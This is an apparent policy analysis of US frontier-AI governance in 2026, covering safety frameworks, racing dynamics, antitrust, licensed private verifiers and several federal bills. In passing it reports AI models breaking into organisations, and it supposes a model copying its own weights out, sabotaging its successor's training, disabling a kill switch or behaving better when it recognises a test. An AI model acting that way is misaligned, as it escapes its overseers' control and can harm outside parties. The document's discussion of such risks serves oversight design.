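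The laws leave the content of a framework largely to the company. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk, and its framework seemed to require additional safeguards against misbehaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about wording that OpenAI had written and could change, because SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

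The fines are too small to change a major decision. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. But the laws do make a broken promise a public and legal matter, and they give the state attorney general a reason to ask for documents.

### Have companies kept their promises?

Independent scorecards from 2025 reflect poorly on AI companies. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project graded companies on the commitments 20 of them made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

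The scorecards mostly measure what companies disclose, so a company that tested thoroughly and published nothing would do badly. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for slower development, which may make its grades harsher. But the events of 2026 suggest that the grades may have been too high. Anthropic had the best grade, yet its framework did not prevent mistakes in setting up tests that led its models to break into four organisations.

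A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

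Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from a determined government, were probably beyond any single company. Tests had also proved less decisive than Anthropic had hoped, which made it hard to show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

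Critics replied that the promise was meant for this situation. Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but took it as a sign that methods for controlling risk were falling behind. He worried that without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web.

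Anthropic is right that one company pausing alone might achieve little, but its critics are also right that a commitment that lapses when rivals press ahead gives those rivals no reason to slow down. Mengesha had identified a smaller version of this problem in Anthropic's earlier policy, which let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without them.

### A race between two companies

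Such promises can fail even when the companies are neither greedy nor dishonest. Suppose companies A and B each promise to pause if their models become too dangerous. The numbers represent how much each company values each outcome and are invented for illustration.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

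Both companies like a joint pause best. If A knew that B would pause, A would pause too, because 10 is more than 8. But A does not know. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B keeps its promise. Then

- pausing is worth 10 × p on average
- racing is worth 8 × p + 4 × (1 − p), or 4 + 4p

Pausing is the better choice for a company only if p, the chance that the other company pauses, is above two-thirds. If A puts p at 60%, pausing is worth 6 to A and racing is worth 6.4, so A races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 4 each, even though both promises were sincere and each company would have got 10 if both had paused.

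The problem grows with the number of companies. The White House accord has six signatories, so each depends on five others. If a joint pause works only when everyone joins, and each of the other five is 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which is already too low.

Faster detection or a penalty for racing could repair this. If outside evaluators working at B quickly told A that B was racing, A could resume before losing everything, and pausing alone might be worth 3 instead of 0. A would then pause as long as p was above one-third. A 2-point penalty for racing, whatever the rival did, would also lower the required level of trust to one-third. A penalty of more than 4 points, far more than a $1 million fine, would make pausing the better choice even if A expected B to race.

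Mengesha proposes a scheme that uses both. Companies and governments would file "if-then" plans with a public registry, stating what they would do in a given emergency, and could post bonds they would forfeit if they failed to act. This would help companies that want to pause together. It would help less if one of them valued winning alone at 12, because that company would race even if it were certain the other would pause.

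### Cooperation and competition law

Rivals could also raise p by talking to each other, as they already do to some extent. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon and has an agreement on sharing information about risks. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

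Agreeing to slow down is legally much riskier. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". For most agreements between competitors, a court weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. But courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without hearing any justification, and an agreement to delay a model looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four ways to organise a pause, all proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

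| How the pause works | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when any of them fails a danger test | Considerable |
| Each company separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere | Serious, though a court might agree to weigh the benefits |
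| The law requires the pause | None |

The legally safe voluntary option therefore fails in the two-company race, while the contract that could fix the race is the option most likely to end up in court. Private parties can sue, often for three times their losses, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes a new lawsuit accusing leading developers of coordinating to slow progress.

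In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October companies were seeking a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is a quote from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

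The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market, as *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out. But some critics don't distinguish between sharing safety information and coordinating development or releases. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that officials from both parties think existing law already allows real safety work, and Lehane saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. They are probably right about sharing test methods and warnings about incidents. Mondaq cautions that the precedent they rely on, a 2014 government statement about sharing cybersecurity threats, does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

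Several fixes would not require a general exemption from antitrust law. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say in advance whether it intends to challenge it. The department and the FTC could also issue clearer guidance. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on replacements in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Restoring the old guidelines would not be enough, because they protected most collaborations only up to a 20% market share and so would be of little use to companies that dominate their market. Neither guidance nor a favourable review would stop a private lawsuit.

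Felstead would like Congress to create an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law. For pauses, he suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output. The amendment would cover pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review. Those conditions answer much of Gomez's objection, particularly if smaller competitors can see the terms and challenge them. They would also make it hard for companies to present an ordinary commercial delay as a safety measure.

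## Can licensed private verifiers do the checking?

The companies that signed the White House accord can hire any outside auditor, and no official has to approve the auditor or its methods. Under licensed verification, private auditors would still do the checking, but the government would decide which ones qualify and could revoke their licenses. Supporters hope to combine the speed and salaries of private business with some public control.

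### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A conventional regulator sets a goal, writes detailed rules for reaching it, and inspects companies against those rules. Hadfield and Clark would leave the goal to the government and give the rules and inspections to competing private regulators. The government would:

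- set an outcome that it can measure, such as a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles for driverless cars
- license several private regulators that it thinks can achieve that outcome
- require each company to hire one of them, and let it switch to another
- measure the results among each regulator's clients, and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target

Suppose one private regulator sends inspectors to garages, while another automatically monitors data from every car and charges half as much. If both sets of cars stay under the crash limit, companies will move to the cheaper regulator. If the cheaper regulator's clients have too many crashes, it loses its licence. Either way, the government does not have to know in advance which method is better.

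The scheme depends on the last step because a regulator can win clients by charging less and demanding less, and only its measured results count against it if it is too lenient.

### Private governance and liability

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapted the idea to frontier AI and made it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards and audit their member companies once a year. Companies that joined would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) when the harm came from customers misusing their models. A company would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover a company's own use of its models, so someone harmed by a model that escaped from an internal test could still sue.

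Ball argues that courts are bad at governing a technology with so many uses. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. If victims of fraud committed with AI could sue the developer, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, and lawyers would go after the richest defendant, who might not be the most culpable.

Whether a developer joins depends on how much it expects to lose in lawsuits. If certification costs $50 million a year, a developer that expects to lose $300 million a year to misuse claims would join, but it would stay out if courts rejected most such claims and its expected loss were $20 million. The company would compare only its own costs, which leave out any harm that never reaches a court, with extinction as the extreme case. Ball nonetheless presents this choice as a fair test between private governance and ordinary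 liability.

Ball proposes a shared penalty to discourage companies from choosing the most lenient body. If a body's poor oversight of one company led to a major harm, the commission could revoke the body's licence, and all its other members would also lose their protection from lawsuits. This threat is less credible in a small industry. If a body covered three of five leading developers, officials might well hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose most of the industry to lawsuits over one member's failure.

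California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, offered a similar bargain. The Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage. The bill did not pass that year, and later amendments gave the licensing to a new state commission. The nonprofit Fathom promotes private verification, and one of its members lists other bills, studies and pilots from California to Connecticut in an opinion piece (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*). Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

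### How the FRONTIER Act's scheme would work

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to undergo verification, and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no protection from lawsuits in return. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised version still relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), as does Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. Broadband Breakfast reported that the revised text had not appeared by November 26, so the July bill remains the best guide to the details. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

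Under the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives, verification would go as follows:

1. An organisation applies to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with a plan. The plan covers its test methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will get problems fixed, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
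2. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier of its choice.
3. The developer gives the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. It may impose narrow security rules, but the verifier must disclose any material limit on what it could examine.
4. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary simultaneously, so the company cannot soften it first. The company has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier has seven more to give an opinion on whether they are enough.
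5. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If it merely finds that an earlier favourable verdict no longer holds, it has seven days to report that.
6. Every year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reports on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

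The 72 hours start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a verifier that first suspects a danger in March and finishes its analysis in May has not missed the deadline. A referral also doesn't stop anything by itself, because the Secretary still has to decide whether to issue an emergency order.

A developer may be able to reject a verdict short of "imminent" without penalty. The bill fines developers that fail to hire a verifier, withhold records or misrepresent what they have done, but it does not list rejecting the verifier's advice as a violation. Suppose a verifier reports that a model's safeguards are inadequate, the company disagrees, and the verifier writes that this reply is inadequate too. The company could then publish a redacted report and keep selling the model, unless the Under Secretary's regulations required corrective action. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to specify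 when such action is required. The verifier would keep its licence, because the bill protects one that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

The scheme could also fail to start, because the duty to hire a verifier never begins if no applicant qualifies for a licence. This is a real possibility, since Khan found in June 2026 that there was no meaningful pool of qualified frontier AI auditors.

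### Following the rules and being safe enough

Auditing compliance means checking whether a company did what it promised, while judging adequacy means deciding whether the promise was good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the first to checking that a student's essay answers the question and the second to judging whether its argument is sound.

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to run a simulated hacking test 50 times before each release, and to review the model further if it attacks an outsider in more than 10 runs. The company counts nine attacks in 50 runs and releases the model. A compliance auditor would confirm that the company followed its framework and give it a clean report. A verifier judging adequacy would ask why an attack rate of 18% is tolerable, whether 50 runs are enough, and whether the model behaved better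 because it recognised the test.

| Scheme | Is it compulsory? | What does the checker judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | No | Whether the company meets the private body's standards |
| SB 813, as introduced | No | Whether the developer meets the licensed body's standards |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Yes | Compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yes | Whether the company follows its own framework |
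| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yes | Whether the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough |

Compliance audits, such as the annual ones Tam describes in Illinois, can catch safeguards that exist on paper but fail in practice, and they require less judgement from the auditor. But they can also reward companies for promising less. A company that completes 480 of 500 promised test runs gets a worse report than one that promises 50 and completes them all. Khan points out that auditing a company against its own framework does not establish whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified.

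The July bill is unclear about whether the government can read unredacted audits. One clause gives officials access to a redacted version, while another requires companies to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants audits for all frontier developers, asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

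AVERI also asked that federal law leave state laws in force until their replacements are ready. The July bill's preemption clause is aimed partly at the Illinois law, so Illinois could have lost its audits before any federal verifier had a licence. Trahan's revision would preserve those audits if they are stricter than the federal rules.

### When the company pays its checker

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company chooses and pays the verifier that will judge it. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that had long required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The plants picked the auditors and paid them directly.

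Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the regulator assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy.

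Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the old rules caused the false reporting, and that replacing a few dishonest auditors would not have solved it.

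The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also concerned something easy to check, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later. A verifier needs much more judgement to decide whether a model is safe enough, which leaves more room for bias and makes bias harder to prove.

Credit ratings are a closer match in that respect, since they are also opinions about events that may never happen. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's had tended to give lower ratings than Moody's, but after it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

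The consequences were far worse three decades later. Issuers of mortgage-backed securities paid for their own ratings and could take their business to whichever agency offered the best one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agencies' models were also part of the cause, because they relied on data from years in which house prices had not fallen nationwide, much as an AI verifier would rely on data from years without a catastrophe.

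King expects verifiers to value their reputations, since no developer would want one known for being slow or incompetent. But developers would be the ones judging those reputations, and they might call a thorough verifier slow. The rating agencies had reputations to protect too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes the GAO's annual report as a sign that the drafters remembered what happened in finance. The report would at least reveal a decline in verifiers' independence, though it would not remove its cause.

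The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work, because it lacks the staff to do it all. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. It later made the software much more powerful and let it act on a single sensor's reading. The FAA's own experts did not have full information about the change. Two planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 after that sensor failed, killing 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure.

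These checkers were on Boeing's payroll, so a licensed verifier would be more independent. The FAA is a more troubling parallel, because it had delegated so much that it struggled to tell which of its delegates' decisions needed a second look. The Under Secretary, whose office gets so little under the July bill, would face the same problem.

### Making verifiers harder to influence

Verifiers could have a strong financial incentive to be lenient. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier charges a developer $20 million a year and hopes to keep its business for five years. An unfavourable report raises the chance that the developer leaves from 5% to 40%, so it costs the verifier 0.35 × $100 million, or $35 million, on average. If losing its licence would cost the verifier $200 million, honesty is the better financial choice only if the chance of being caught for leniency is above 35/200,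 or 17.5%. If only a catastrophe would expose the error, and the chance of one is 0.1%, the expected penalty for leniency is $200,000.

Random assignment removes most of the $35 million, because the client can no longer threaten to switch verifiers. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a similar system, in which a board would assign credit-rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study and the board was never created. In AI, random assignment would help less if only two or three verifiers had licences, but it would still stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

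Pooled fees would complete the separation between verifiers and developers. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would pay the verifiers from it. The July bill has the Under Secretary collect registration fees from large developers, and Congress could extend that mechanism. The bill forbids companies to make a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, and bars financial interests between auditor and company. It sets no such rules for the verifiers of the largest developers, even though these verifiers' judgements matter more. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for them.

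Khan recommends rotating verifiers as well as selecting them independently. In financial auditing, EU law generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, and US law makes the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five. Ten years would be far too long in AI, but replacing a verifier every year would waste the months it spent learning how the company works. A fixed term of perhaps three years, with an overlap between the old and new verifiers, would be a reasonable compromise. It should also stop a company from dismissing its verifier early, which the July bill does not expressly prevent.

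Back-checks raise the chance that a verifier who files a bad report gets caught. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but doesn't require any. In the example above, rechecking one report in five would be enough if the second team caught every bad report. If it caught only half, the government would have to recheck more than 35% of reports. The second team should come from the government or from a verifier with no stake in the result.

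Liability would add to the penalty, but the bill mostly rules it out. After a catastrophe, people could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, so a verifier that was merely careless would owe them nothing. Some protection is reasonable, because no verifier could insure itself against an AI catastrophe and unlimited liability might leave nobody willing to do the work. In 2010 Congress exposed credit-rating agencies to more liability for ratings quoted in official documents for investors. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, sales of some new bonds stalled, and within days the US securities regulator waived its requirement for ratings. But officials could still make a careless verifier forfeit a bond worth several years of fees after a bad back-check, without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

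These remedies would work against the original idea of a market, in which companies choose their verifier and that choice keeps prices down. Ball would protect independence mainly through staffing rules, such as making verifiers' employees sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off verifiers' boards. These rules address personal interests, but verifiers would still depend on their clients for income. It would be better for verifiers to compete for the regulator's approval. The regulator could assign more companies to the verifiers whose work holds up best in back-checks, which would still reward better methods.

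### Is the government too slow to do it?

Supporters of private verification reply that the realistic alternative is worse. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. A private body can hire quickly, pay more than a ministry, and change its tests without a formal rulemaking. Ball adds that AI will probably transform inspection, for instance through agents that monitor a company continuously, and that nobody can predict which approach will work best. If the government licensed five verifiers with five methods and one failed, the other four would still be useful. A single agency that chose the wrong method could miss the same danger at every company.

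Their argument is stronger on methods than on staff. Verifiers would add to the competition between AI companies and the government for the same small group of people. Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press that more powerful models are also harder to oversee, partly because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A verifier without clearances could not use classified intelligence about how a hostile state might misuse a model.

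Khan compares the proposals with FedRAMP, a federal programme that relies on accredited private assessors because there are too many cloud computing services for officials to check. That reason is weak for frontier AI, which has only a handful of companies, though Khan accepts that a mixture of public and private assessors could make sense as models and internal uses multiply. King, who strongly supports the FRONTIER Act, also wants Congress to invest heavily in the government's own testing body.

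The supporters' reply therefore justifies hiring private experts, but not letting AI companies choose them. A government that is short of staff can contract with specialists and still decide which companies they check.

### Judging verifiers by a disaster that must never happen

Hadfield and Clark's last step requires results that the government can measure. Driverless cars crash often enough for the government to count the crashes. But if safety measures worked at all, a catastrophe from frontier AI would be so rare that its absence would prove very little.

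Suppose two verifiers have two clients each. Each of the first verifier's clients has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each of the second's has a 0.01% chance. Over ten years, the first verifier has an 82% chance of a clean record (0.99^20), and the second has a 99.8% chance. The first is allowing a hundred times as much risk, but the government would most likely see two perfect records. If the first also charged less, companies that had a choice would move to it. If the catastrophe were existential, even one failure would come too late to correct the market.

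Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in the field. That could work for smaller harms such as break-ins by AI agents. For larger harms, the bill relies on letting the government revoke a licence if the models a verifier approved do not achieve "acceptable levels" of risk reduction. Officials could act on this before anyone is hurt, but they would need their own view of what is acceptable and the expertise to defend it in court. A government that licensed private verifiers because it lacked such expertise would still need much of it.

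Near misses are more frequent than catastrophes, so they could help regulators compare verifiers. But a simple count would make a verifier look worse if its clients monitor well and so notice more incidents. It would be fairer to measure how quickly clients detect and contain incidents, though the results would still depend partly on how dangerous each client's models are.

The government could also test verifiers directly by planting a flaw in a model and asking them to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise of this kind at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could use the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. A regulator could run a similar exercise every year with new flaws and withdraw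 the licence of a verifier that kept missing them. Passing would show that a verifier can find the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant, but a model capable of causing an existential catastrophe might have flaws that nobody has thought of.

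## Should governments be able to approve or stop a model?

A verifier that finds an imminent danger under the FRONTIER Act can only refer it to the Commerce Secretary. Someone in government then needs the power to act, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute gave anyone a power designed for that. In June the Commerce Department improvised by putting export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from the public (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A legal technology company sued, and members of both parties asked for the legal basis. By the end of the month the department had lifted the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

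MeriTalk reports that the administration's executive order of the same month expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Yet Hashim and colleagues think a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. In this situation, a developer cannot easily tell when it needs permission or who must give it.

### Four powers

If officials had to approve a model before training, they could stop a dangerous one from being built, and there would be no weights to steal. Deciding this early would also avoid wasting money on a model that is later blocked. The owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion building it, but local governments refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed in 1989 without ever operating commercially. A company that has already spent billions on training a model will also fight hard to use it. But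 before training, officials would have no model to test. They could judge the company's security and testing plans, but they would have to guess at the model's abilities from earlier models.

If a model needs approval before internal use or release, officials can examine the finished model before anyone depends on it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the approval before release is also the last point at which a refusal can work. Internal use needs its own approval, because a model can do harm before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

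Emergency suspension leaves most models unaffected and lets officials respond to dangers that testing missed, such as a newly discovered way to bypass a model's filters. But someone has to notice the danger first, and an order can stop only the copies that the developer still controls.

A standing ban makes most sense if no available evidence could justify approval. Suppose a careful regulator has a 1% chance of approving a lethal model each time it decides. After 50 approvals, the chance of at least one fatal mistake is 39% (1 − 0.99^50). A ban avoids this repeated risk but also forgoes whatever good the banned systems would have done.

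### One model under three bills

Suppose a very large developer finishes training a model on March 1. In simulations, the model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server in 4 of 100 runs. The company believes its monitors would catch a real attempt. It wants to have the model do AI research inside the company from April 1 and to sell it from June 1. Assume each bill is fully in force.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In October he had argued that there was "too much profit motive" and too much of a collective action problem for companies to police themselves (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). Under his bill, the company could not release the model for sale on June 1 without the regulator's approval. Hashim and colleagues mention approval only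 for release. If the requirement covers only release, the company could still start using the model internally on April 1, and a system that tries to copy itself would spend months helping to build its successor.

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would address this gap. Government evaluators would test a model before internal use and before release, and the model would have to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

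Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the company would choose both dates, and the Secretary could intervene only with an emergency order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the time limits, which might apply as follows:

- April 10: the verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has until April 13 to refer the matter.
- April 15: the Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
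- May 30: the provisional order expires after 45 days. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.
- August 28: the final order expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.

The company could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and after that to the appeals court. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows partial orders, so the Secretary could let safety researchers study the model while barring it from other AI research.

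| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use on April 1 | Apparently the company's choice | Government tests the model first | The company's choice |
| Release on June 1 | Needs approval | Must meet federal standards; the Secretary can block it | The company's choice |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators | Independent verification organizations |

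The Secretary might well lose at the hearing. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and the company would argue that four attempts in a simulation, with working monitors, do not meet that definition. A model that was subtly sabotaging its successor's training would be even harder to fit into it. Emergency orders suit an attack already under way, but a slower loss of control may not look imminent until an order to the developer can no longer stop it.

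Until officials decide, the MONITOR bill keeps a model off the market, whereas the FRONTIER bill lets it go on sale.

### Growth limits, liability and an 18-month gap

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow, restrict the inputs used to develop them, and require companies to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

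Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. If a company with 100,000 AI chips were allowed to use only 10,000 of them for research done by AI, an inspector could check its usage logs without having to determine how capable the models are. The cap would become less restrictive over time, though, as the same chips did more useful work.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the victim would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. This would close the gap in hacking law, which requires the offender to act knowingly. Liability cannot deter extinction, but making companies pay for every small escape gives them a reason to fix weaknesses that could also allow a large one.

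Most of these provisions would take effect only 18 months after enactment, so if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the testing and growth limits would begin in September 2028. But the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. For its first year and a half, the strongest of the three bills would work much like the FRONTIER Act. Congress could shorten the delay by applying interim standards to the few largest developers while officials write the full rules.

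### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants a law to slow recursive self-improvement. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei's main proposal for slowing development is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model could help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor, and that Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety work.

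Making each new generation of model wait before it can start work on the next slows development more as research gets faster. The table assumes such a wait, and assumes that automated research takes either 30 days or 3 days to produce each generation.

| Wait | Generations a year if research takes 30 days | Generations a year if research takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 122 |
| 14 days | 8 | 21 |
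| 60 days | 4 | 6 |
| 90 days | 3 | 4 |

With a 90-day wait, making research ten times faster adds only one generation a year. With Anthropic's 14 days, it adds thirteen.

A company could weaken the limit in at least two ways. It could make many small improvements, none of which counts as a "much stronger" model. It could also use older models for research during the wait, so that each new generation is a bigger jump than the last. A law would need to measure improvement cumulatively, for example against the last model that completed the full wait. Officials would also need to test the new model during the wait, because otherwise they would delay a dangerous model without identifying it.

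### Kill switches and a ban

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days of enactment, and companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is about 15% of daily revenue, which is substantial but perhaps not enough to deter a company that thinks it is about to win the AI race.

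A shutdown order is useless if the company cannot carry it out, so the bill would complement any of the other three. Its main weakness is technical, because a switch in a company's data centre would not stop a copy running on hijacked computers elsewhere, and an agent with administrator access might disable the switch. Regular drills would help, particularly if testers let a capable model try to prevent its own shutdown in a simulation.

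Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote in reply to Amodei (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams, 2026). On September 23, he and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit companies from developing or deploying superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Barrett, 2026).

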